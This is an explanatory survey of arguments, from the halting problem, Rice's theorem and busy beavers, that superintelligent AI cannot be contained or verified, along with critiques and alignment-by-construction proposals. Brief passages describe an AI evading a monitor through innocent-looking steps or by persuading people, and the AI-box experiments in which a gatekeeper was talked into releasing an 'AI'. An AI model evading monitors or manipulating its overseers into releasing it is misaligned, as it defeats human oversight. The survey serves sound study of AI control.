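# Claimed proofs that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled

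## What a proof of uncontrollability would have to show

An uncontrollability argument is an argument that humans could not control a superintelligent AI even in principle, however much time and skill they had. Several authors have made such arguments since about 2016, and some present theirs as mathematical proofs. Most of the arguments rest on the theory of computation, especially the halting problem and Rice's theorem. Others start from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisms), the limits of prediction and explanation, or paradoxes about obeying orders.

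### Superintelligence and the control problem

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book on the subject also discusses the control problem, which is how humans can keep a more capable AI system within limits they set. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his two classes of remedy. Capability control limits what the system can do through boxing (physical or informational isolation), incentives (dependence on a reward that humans administer), stunting (inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the system down when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the goals the system pursues. Designers might write ethical principles into it, teach it to stay within certain constraints,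 give it a procedure for finding better moral rules, or add AI to a mind that is already benign, such as a human one.

Containment, a form of capability control, means preventing a system from harming the world by restricting what it can do or which of its programs may run. Motivation selection aims at alignment, which means that the system pursues what humans intend or value, however one specifies that target. Some writers group the two together. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a narrow control problem, staying in control of a superintelligent system, from a wide one, making sure that the system turns out well by human standards, which is often called value alignment. The difference matters because a proof against one kind of method may not apply to the other. Even if somebody proved that nobody can contain a hostile superintelligence, people might still be able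 to build one that was not hostile.

What a proof would have to show also depends on how strictly it defines control. *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) defines complete control as full predictability of the system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, so a single unforeseen action is enough to refute it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses a weaker definition, in which one system controls another if it can influence the other so as to reach the states it desires. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and excludes goals that break the laws of physics or probability. Under that definition, a proof that some guarantee is mathematically unattainable would show that the guarantee was a bad goal, and people without it could still be in control.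 Readers therefore need to check which definition of control an impossibility proof uses.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways he and his colleagues used the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof conditional on specified axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". He admits that all his own uses had been of the second kind. A feeling of impossibility often reflects the state of a person's understanding and can fade after a year or two of work, whereas a proof still holds. For example, people who understand gears can prove that no arrangement of gears obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine.

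An impossibility result is a proof that nothing can satisfy a stated list of conditions, given stated assumptions. For example, no procedure that uses only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. This theorem is beyond dispute, but it rules out only a general procedure with those tools. The same tools can trisect some angles, such as a right angle, and adding two marks to the ruler makes it possible to trisect any angle.

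As Yudkowsky (2008) points out in a book chapter on AI and global risk, a claim of impossibility covers every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will, so one counterexample refutes it. The claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory covers every possible mind design, including human minds. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) quotes both passages in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* and takes up the challenge of showing impossibility in the mathematical sense, with proofs where he can find them.

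### Programs, halting and Rice's theorem

The mathematics begins with Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Under the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, anything an algorithm can compute can be computed by some Turing machine, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable here. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine and an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. An ordinary computer can do the same within the limits of its memory.

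A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about every member of a set of inputs, such as "is this number prime?". The problem is decidable if a single program always stops and gives the correct answer for every input, and undecidable if no program does. Undecidability concerns only infinite families of questions. For one question, or a finite list of them, a correct program always exists, since a programmer could in principle write the answers into a table. (Finding out what to put in the table may be hard, but that is a different difficulty.)

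The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops on a given input. The usual proof that it is undecidable, which the lecture notes *Computability theory* give in a few lines, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a program H exists which takes any program and any input, always stops, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
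3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "runs forever", and H was wrong. If D loops, H must have output "halts", and H was wrong again.

So H cannot exist, but D's behavior can still be known. D is built to do the opposite of what H outputs, so anyone who runs H on D can see the output and infer what D does. Another checker can be right about D, although it will fail on a program built the same way against it. Banning self-referential programs would do little to avoid undecidability. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) reaches the same result without any self-reference, starting from the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers.

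Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in the early 1950s. Each program computes a partial function, a rule that assigns an output to some inputs and leaves the others (those on which the program never stops) without one. Number the programs, and write φ_x for the partial function that program x computes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem in its standard form. Let P be a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then the set

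I_P = { x : φ_x ∈ P }

is undecidable. In words, no program can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the function it computes has property P, unless all computable functions have P or none do.

Any checker for P could be turned into a checker for halting. We assume that the function with no outputs lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property) and choose a program F whose function has P. To find out whether a machine M halts on input w, we write a program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like F. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as F and so has P. If M never halts on w, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks P. A checker for P would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The 2016 proof against containment has the same structure, with a program that harms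 humans in place of F.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what programs compute, not how they are written. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they apply the theorem to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. Without it the theorem is false, because having at most 100 states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. Gumbau Mezquita includes the restriction and adds that the theorem applies to safety because safety is about what a system does. But a property of a program's text can guarantee a property of its behavior. Programs without loops or recursion always halt, so a programmer who accepts only those can be sure that every accepted program halts, though this rule also rejects many other programs that would halt.

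A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, though it may reject safe ones. A complete checker approves every safe program. For an undecidable property, no checker that always gives an answer is both sound and complete. Either soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone. For example, a checker that rejects every program is sound, so the practical question is how many useful systems a sound checker approves.

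### The common form of the arguments

None of these theorems mentions superintelligence, and it takes an argument to connect them with it. Nearly all of the arguments have the same outline:

1. Controlling a superintelligence requires X.
2. X is impossible.
3. Therefore controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

Yampolskiy states the principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an article for *Nautilus*, he and his co-author Hunt say control requires the ability to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Other authors say control requires something else, such as a test that recognizes every harmful program or a controller as complex as the system it controls.

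The argument that control requires X, that X is impossible, and that control is therefore impossible is logically valid, so any fault must lie in the premises. Although there is often a theorem showing that X is impossible, no theorem shows that control requires X, because the axioms of computability theory contain nothing about people, institutions or harm. This second claim is the linking premise, the non-mathematical step from a theorem to a claim about real AI systems. To support it, a proof has to show that control needs exactly the X that the theorem rules out. For example, a theorem may rule out perfect forecasts of everything a system will do, while the system's operators need only be confident that it will stay within certain bounds. An argument that uses the strong sense of "predict" when citing the theorem and the weak sense when describing control proves nothing, even if both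 premises are true when read separately.

Some versions do not rest on a theorem. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, an argument that Yampolskiy gave in an interview, where he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The argument's premises include that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The record of buggy software is evidence, perhaps good evidence, about what to expect, and it supports "impossible" in Yudkowsky's weaker sense.

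Brcic and Yampolskiy's own survey marks this difference in its table of impossibility results, which has a column for whether each result has a proof. The entries for Rice's theorem and the uncontainability of superintelligence are an unqualified yes. The entry for the uncontrollability of AI, which refers to Yampolskiy's work, is a yes with the mark for "not rigorous" and the note "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results based on deduction, such as the halting problem and Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security.

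### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim in this literature is undecidability, which means that for every checker, there is some system that it misjudges or never reaches an answer on. The theorems prove this claim.

A stronger claim is that some particular system defeats every checker, so it can never be certified. Undecidability alone doesn't show this. It shows that every checker fails on some system, which may be a different system for each checker. For any given system, one of two trivial programs is right: the one that always outputs "safe" or the one that always outputs "unsafe". The difficulty is knowing which. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically listable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an AI could be safe even though a given framework cannot prove it. A stronger framework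 may supply the missing proof, however, if people have reason to trust it. He also distinguishes a universal verifier from the inspection of a single system. His results leave it possible to verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though this may take a prohibitive amount of computation. They rule out any algorithm that could extend the certificate to whatever the system turns itself into next.

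The claim that matters for AI risk, that every superintelligence escapes control, is much stronger than the other two and does not follow from them. Designers choose what they build, so even if some system defeats their checker, theirs may not be such a system. And a system that nobody can certify may still behave well, just as a program may halt although nobody has proved that it will. Programmers routinely write programs that they know will halt, despite the halting theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues note in their glossary that some programs can be predicted to halt, though the theorem shows that not all can.

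A proof of uncontrollability would have to show that, for every system capable enough to count as a superintelligence, every method of capability control or motivation selection fails, whether used alone or in combination. It would also have to use a definition of control that people have reason to care about. A perfect guarantee would mean that failure cannot happen under any circumstances the specification covers. Proving that such a guarantee is impossible would not rule out sufficient control, which only requires keeping the probability of an unacceptable outcome below a stated level.

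### How the literature developed

The arguments grew out of practical work on confinement. In a 2012 paper, Yampolskiy proposed ways to make an AI's "box" more secure, such as allowing it only yes-or-no answers, and advised that nobody should ever let an AI out, but he offered no proof that control was impossible. The first claimed proof came in July 2016, when *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) derived the impossibility of containment from the halting problem. Its abstract called "such containment" impossible, which became "total containment" in the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. The later version also grants that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

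Yampolskiy widened the question from containment to control as a whole in a 2020 preprint, which became a journal paper in 2022. He believed it was the first paper devoted entirely to whether the control problem is solvable. It combines a dilemma about four types of control with a long survey of impossibility results from other fields. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, has separate chapters on unpredictability, unexplainability, unverifiability and uncontrollability.

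More proofs have appeared since then, and most concern verifying alignment or some other property. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims five independent proofs. One is that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which would make it decidable but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow in the hardest cases. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no computable certifier of artificial general intelligence is both sound and complete. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI uprising inevitable?* (2026), researchers from Oxford and elsewhere argued in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, using Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that full control of superintelligence is logically impossible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends the method to systems that search for improved versions of themselves, and concedes that its first theorem, on certifying an improvement, comes close to restating Rice's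 theorem.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Yao and other recent work to support his thesis that alignment is not solvable. But he describes the findings as worst-case results, meaning theorems about the hardest instances of a problem. He writes that they do not imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify.

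## The halting-problem argument against containment

The first claimed proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues, concerns containing an AI with a checker that examines a program before it runs and blocks it if it would harm anyone. They prove that no checker can make this decision correctly for every program. The Max Planck Society's press release on the 2021 version, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented the result as showing that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". That claim is much broader than the theorem and depends on additional premises.

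### The proof step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a generous assumption, namely that people could write down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Containment would then need two functions:

- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world.
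- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It disables R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.

Control can be no more reliable than Harm, so the proof is about Harm. It uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time. T has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

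The argument then goes as follows.

1. *Theorem 1.* Suppose that Harm answers correctly for every program and input. Then Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The harming problem is therefore undecidable.
2. *Assumption 2.* A superintelligence and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. So R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, D includes every input that such a machine can take, and R's language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans().
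3. *Corollary 3.* The containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.
4. *Conclusion.* Nobody can contain a superintelligence.

The proof of Theorem 1 is correct. Corollary 3 is also proved if "the containment problem" means computing Control for all programs and all inputs, but it then follows from Theorem 1 alone and has nothing to do with superintelligence. A conclusion about superintelligence also requires Assumption 2. The paper adopts this assumption because it fits Bostrom's notion of superintelligence, rather than deriving it from computability theory.

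Theorem 1 applies even to programs as simple as the two-line HaltHarm. Synced (2021) reported that Alfonseca also believes it will be impossible to fully control AI agents that only match human intelligence across a wide variety of fields. The theorem supports this claim and the one about superintelligence equally well.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a solution to the harming problem must simulate R in isolation and see what happens. The proof does not need this claim, which is not true in general. For example, if a program only prints one line and stops, a reader can tell from the code that it is harmless without running it.

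### What Assumption 2 adds

Undecidability can arise even for a single program, because that program can face infinitely many inputs. This answers the objection that a superintelligence would be one program, whereas undecidability concerns infinitely many. For example, a robot could obey every instruction of the form "run this program, and if it finishes, hurt somebody". The robot's own program never changes, but no checker can work out for every such instruction whether the robot will hurt somebody. Assumption 2 seems meant to put every superintelligence in the robot's position.

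However, the assumption is too weak to do that. It lets R simulate any Turing machine and gives R's language a harmful operation, but it does not connect the two. Consider an interpreter that runs any program it receives in isolation and then discards the result. It can simulate every Turing machine, and Alfonseca and colleagues themselves assume that these simulations harm nobody. It is therefore easy to decide whether the interpreter harms anyone, since it never does, even though whether it halts on a given input is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues say that a machine which can simulate every Turing machine is, for their purpose, a superset of the Turing machines, but such a machine need not act in the world as those machines would. For harm to become undecidable, the system's harmful actions have to depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations, as the robot's do.

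Assumption 2 also requires unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without new input or doing harm, it has repeated a state and will loop forever harmlessly. The harming problem is therefore decidable in principle for real computers. But *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which builds on HaltHarm, proves that a checker that is right about every program of this size must take on the order of 2^*m* steps on some of them. Even for a few hundred bits, that is more steps than any computer could ever take.

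### Arbitrary programs and built systems

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the paper with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but rejects the use that Alfonseca and colleagues make of it. The theorem rules out a single procedure that can judge every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Engineers reason every day about what much larger programs will do, and researchers in formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to check software) have shown that an operating system was correctly implemented. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

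CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this problem and used Assumption 2 to address it. If a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine, then checking the superintelligence would mean checking every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran arbitrary programs would hardly count as superintelligent, since most of them would be useless to it. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing what they work out.

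CSER argues only that computability theory does not make advanced AI impossible to predict. It also says that such programs may be very complex and have unintended consequences, which it regards as a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue in their paper that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence, they say, would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so a system restricted enough to verify would be too weak to be worth having.

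This may turn out to be right, but it is a forecast about engineering that the paper does not prove. The choice of language matters very little, because CSER's one-line program can also be written in a Turing-complete language. The important question is whether a program can be both capable enough to help with an epidemic and regular enough for people to prove useful things about it. Nobody has built such a program or shown that it cannot exist. CSER's proposal also has a practical difficulty. As Pérez-Acle notes, language models that use tools already submit code that reads data and takes actions, so developers have not followed the advice to keep AI away from new subroutines. They could still restrict which of those subroutines run, but then they would again need a checker.

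Yampolskiy, who believes that AI is uncontrollable, concedes that safety researchers are "theoretically" correct that people can design a particular AI with the safety properties they want, instead of having to judge an arbitrary one that arrived as if from aliens. But he argues that this will not happen. A top machine learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to 9%, which leaves a probability of around 91% that humanity will have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

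Conference attendance is a rough guide to who will build what, but the word "arbitrary" is a more serious problem. In Rice's theorem, handling arbitrary programs means being right about all of them, including any that somebody wrote to defeat the checker. An AI that careless developers built is arbitrary only in the sense that nobody selected it for safety. It may well be dangerous, and it may be too opaque for anyone to analyze, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a good checker would fail on it. Pérez-Acle tested how common such failures are by simulating 2.2 million random programs, along with adversarial ones that he designed to refer to themselves. The failures came from the adversarial programs and were rare among the random ones. This shows that a program not designed for safety isn't necessarily undecidable in practice, but small random programs are a poor model of an AI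 system, so the result doesn't show that real systems would be easy to check.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) had also granted that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is "in every sense fully controllable". He restricts his analysis to what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and reasons correctly that a solution for this case would also cover the easier ones. However, a proof that the hardest case has no solution leaves open whether the easier cases have one.

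### A checker that blocks what it cannot certify

The proof also depends on its definition of containment. A containment procedure must let a program run if and only if the program does no harm, so it has to be both sound and complete. Theorem 1 rules this out for any procedure that always gives an answer. Blocking every program would prevent all harm, but it would not count as containment under this definition because it would also block harmless programs.

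Alfonseca and colleagues justify this demanding requirement by pointing out that people could isolate an AI completely, for instance in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that keeps out radio signals), but would then lose its benefits. Still, containment in the ordinary sense requires only a sound checker, so people who care most about safety can give up completeness.

Suppose a checker has one hour to look for a proof that a program will never do harm. It approves the program if it finds a proof and blocks the program otherwise. Suppose also, as in the original proof, that a program can do harm only by calling HarmHumans(). The table shows what happens to three short programs.

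| Program | Is it harmful? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Add up the numbers from 1 to 100, print the total and stop. | No | Approved, because it contains no harmful operation |
| B. Add up the same numbers, print the total and call HarmHumans(). | Yes | Blocked |
| C. Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and call HarmHumans() at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. | Only if Goldbach's conjecture is false | Blocked, because the checker finds no proof either way |

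Program C is adapted from Pérez-Acle. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no counterexample, so a test run of C would look harmless for as long as anyone watched it. If the conjecture is true, the checker has blocked a harmless program, which is a failure of completeness that hurts nobody.

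How serious the mistake is depends on what C was for. A mathematician who wants to look for a counterexample can change the last step so that the program prints the number instead of calling HarmHumans(). The checker immediately approves this version, which does the same search, even though the conjecture is still unsettled and nobody knows whether the program will ever stop. A blocking checker becomes an obstacle only when people cannot rewrite useful programs in a form it can certify.

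Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that every sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. Every unsafe program can eventually be exposed by simulating it until it does something forbidden, but no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program. For any given sound checker, he shows how to write a safe program that it misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe. Rejecting a program like this is no practical loss. He also proves that if some decidable set contains every program a gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, the gatekeeper can always reach a verdict and meet both requirements. The halting problem does not determine whether the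 AI systems people want would fit into such a set.

If Alfonseca and colleagues are right about how little verification can currently handle, a blocking checker would reject most of the systems that people want to use. Harm also isn't a distinct operation that a checker can recognize in a program. The same email may be harmless to one reader and ruinous to another, so somebody would have to define harm precisely before a checker could look for it. Both difficulties are serious, but neither comes from the halting problem.

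The one-hour limit also addresses a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, raised in the press release. He said that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, which would make it unusable because people couldn't tell whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. With the limit, if the operators have no answer after an hour, they keep the program switched off.

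People can also contain a program without predicting what it will do. They could run HaltHarm inside a monitor that blocks HarmHumans(). If T never halts, the program never reaches HarmHumans(), and if T halts, the monitor blocks it. Neither case requires solving the halting problem. This works only if the monitor can recognize a harmful act before it takes effect. A superintelligence might do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, or by persuading people to act for it, and a monitor could easily miss either. But the monitor would then fail because the system was capable enough to evade it, which is a different argument from the proof's.

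### Busy beavers

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns all the Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some halt and others run forever. Among those that halt, the busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most nonblank symbols on the tape. Radó also defined S(*n*), the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

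No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape by running each machine for S(*n*) steps, since a machine that hasn't stopped by then never will.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare preventing programs from harming people to preventing them from being busy beavers. They write that the busy beavers are known exactly only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 other machines would run forever. They argue that if such small machines are this hard to judge, judging a superintelligence for harm must be harder still.

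This was accurate in 2021, but the five-state case has since been solved. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers announced the proof in July 2024, in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024), and showed that the 1989 machine was the winner. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers reduced about 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and machines that differ only in instructions they never use. They ran each remaining machine through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". Most of the deciders prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of configurations that includes its starting point, that it can never leave, and in which it never halts.

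None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, checked the whole argument. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove these values.

The proof does not contradict the undecidability of the busy beaver problem, because there are only finitely many five-state machines. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point in the 2021 version of their paper, though not in the 2016 preprint. They say the problem may be solvable for a given *n*, but the algorithm that solves it has to become more complex without limit as *n* grows.

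S may already be too hard to determine for machines with six states. Blanchard and colleagues report that the current six-state champion runs for more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. They had about 1,214 six-state machines left to settle. One of these, called Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces *x* with 3*x*/2 if *x* is even and with (3*x* − 1)/2 if it is odd. It halts if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,394, but nobody knows how to prove that it will not happen. The standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove the value of S for 748 states.

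The illustration supports the claim that a complete answer becomes very hard very quickly, but it is a poor guide to containing an AI. The busy beaver problem requires determining whether each machine of a given size halts, so the people who solved the five-state case had to analyze even the thirteen machines that their deciders could not settle. Somebody building a system can avoid such machines by choosing a design that is easier to analyze.

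Harm is also not the harder problem "from a computability point of view", contrary to what Alfonseca and colleagues suggest. If harm means calling an explicit operation, a solution to the halting problem would settle both questions, and a solution to either question would settle the halting problem. An AI system is harder to judge than a five-state machine because it is larger, it interacts with the world, and harm has no precise definition. The 2024 proof doesn't remove those difficulties, since its machines had only a handful of states and the question about each of them was exact.

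## Rice's theorem applied to intelligence, morality and alignment

The containment proof concerns a single property, harming humans. Rice's theorem seems to extend the same reasoning to anything people might want to know about a machine before they switch it on. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues drew this conclusion about superintelligence itself, arguing that no procedure can decide which programs display it, so people "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". Others make similar claims about ethics and alignment. Brcic and Yampolskiy call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving limits of this kind "within its assumptions", and they list the unverifiability of robot ethics as proven.

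The argument goes as follows.

1. Whether a machine is aligned (or moral, or superintelligent) depends only on the function that its program computes.
2. Some programs have this property and others lack it.
3. By Rice's theorem, no program can therefore answer the question correctly for every machine.

Premise 2 is hard to deny for anybody who thinks superintelligence is possible. If it were impossible, a checker that always answered "no" would always be right. The dispute is about premise 1. Even if the argument succeeds, people might still recognize a superintelligence from what it has done, just as they know that a program halts once it has stopped.

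### Properties of functions and properties of machines

Under Rice's theorem, two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input, regardless of how long they take, what hardware they run on or what their outputs control. All three can affect whether anybody gets hurt.

The surroundings are the easiest to deal with. A program that outputs "open the valve" is harmless in a simulator but may be deadly in a chemical plant, so the function it computes doesn't by itself determine whether it is safe. But if the designers specify how the plant responds to every output, then each function either leads to harm in that plant or doesn't, and Rice's theorem applies. Alfonseca and colleagues do something similar by making the state of the world part of the program's input.

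Whether a machine is safe can also depend on its timing and hardware, which Rice's theorem does not cover because it concerns only the function a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, imagines an autonomous bus carrying schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car head-on. A program that needs a minute to choose may compute the same function as one that chooses in time, but its answer would come too late. Fox also describes two machines with identical outputs, one of which writes a secret in its memory and erases it before answering, so anyone who can watch the memory learns the secret. A machine might also need so much energy that running it would be a disaster, whatever it computed.

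### Fox's objection

Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on which function a machine computes. Otherwise it is syntactic, like having exactly 100 states. Rice's theorem implies that every non-trivial semantic trait, meaning one that some machines have and others lack, is undecidable. Fox proves that combining semantic traits with "and" and "or" always gives another semantic trait, so a non-trivial list of purely semantic traits is undecidable too. A non-trivial list can be decidable only if it includes something about how the machine works.

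Rice's theorem does not apply to a requirement that a machine answer within a time limit. Fox calls a trait time-bounded if there is a computable function ξ such that every machine with the trait answers any input of length *n* within ξ(*n*) steps. Adding enough useless loops to such a machine makes it exceed the limit without changing the function it computes. The slower machine lacks the trait, so the trait is syntactic.

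Fox conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence are all time-bounded. He reasons that ChatGPT would seem less intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, that a machine that almost always deliberates for too long is not moral, and that a superintelligence must beat humans even at bullet chess, where players have very little time. He thinks containment is syntactic too, because of leaks like the erased secret. He concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to rely on Rice's theorem, and that nobody has yet shown whether these traits are decidable.

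Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover time-bounded traits. But he doesn't prove that any of the traits he discusses is decidable, and he points out that syntactic traits can be undecidable. One example is having an even number of states and halting on every input. A checker for this trait could be used to determine whether any machine halts on every input, since adding an unused state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even.

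Fox also offers a test, under which a trait is undecidable if it consists of all the machines that compute certain functions plus a finite, nonzero number of others. He suggests that this test might settle the question for intelligence and morality once people have defined them precisely. However, the test can never apply to a time-bounded trait, because for any given function, some of the machines that compute it are too slow, so if his conjectures are right, he needs a different method.

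Morality can be proved undecidable without Rice's theorem under at least one natural definition. Suppose a machine counts as moral if it never gives a harmful answer and always answers within a generous time limit that grows with the length of the input. HaltHarm, the program from the containment proof, cannot be used to prove this trait undecidable, because it fails the definition whether or not the machine T inside it halts. If T halts, HaltHarm does harm, and if T runs forever, HaltHarm misses the deadline. A different program, N, avoids this problem. Given an input of *n* symbols, N runs T for *n* steps, then gives a harmful answer if T has halted and a harmless one otherwise. N always meets the deadline, and all its answers are harmless if and only if T never halts. A checker for this kind of morality would therefore solve the halting problem, so the trait is undecidable even though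 the deadline puts it outside the scope of Rice's theorem.

The HaltHarm construction is enough to prove that containment is undecidable. A machine that runs T and then outputs a secret is contained in Fox's sense if and only if T never halts, provided running T leaks nothing. The original proof about harm did not use Rice's theorem, so Fox's objection does not affect it.

Fox expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper over text chat to release it. Yudkowsky succeeded three times. This is evidence that people make poor gatekeepers, but it doesn't bear on whether a program could correctly sort machines into contained and uncontained ones.

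### Alignment by construction

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem and ends with a proposal for building safe AI. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), develops the proof and the proposal at greater length.

They assume that people have already solved outer alignment, the problem of specifying what they want. The specification is a judge, a program J(*i*, *o*) that returns True if output *o* is acceptable for input *i* and False otherwise. The remaining problem is inner alignment, which here means that a model satisfies the judge on every input. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary model does so. Their proof follows the usual one for Rice's theorem, and they acknowledge that their article rephrases established theorems.

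Like CSER, they stress the word "arbitrary". Instead of training a model and then trying to certify it, designers could start from a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only through operations proved to preserve alignment. This would give them infinitely many aligned systems without needing a checker that works on every program. Alfonseca and colleagues treat the same theorem as a reason to think containment is impossible. Both positions are compatible with the mathematics, and the disagreement is about whether people can build useful systems this way.

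The simplest design that Melo and colleagues describe is a filter. The judge checks each output before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects one, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system therefore satisfies the judge, whatever model is inside.

The filter works only if the model halts, since otherwise there may be no output to examine. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an AI agent runs a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach, within a limited number of steps, a final state that no input can make it leave. A simple counter could enforce this. They would also keep the set of final states small, perhaps about 2^5, so that specialists could examine each one.

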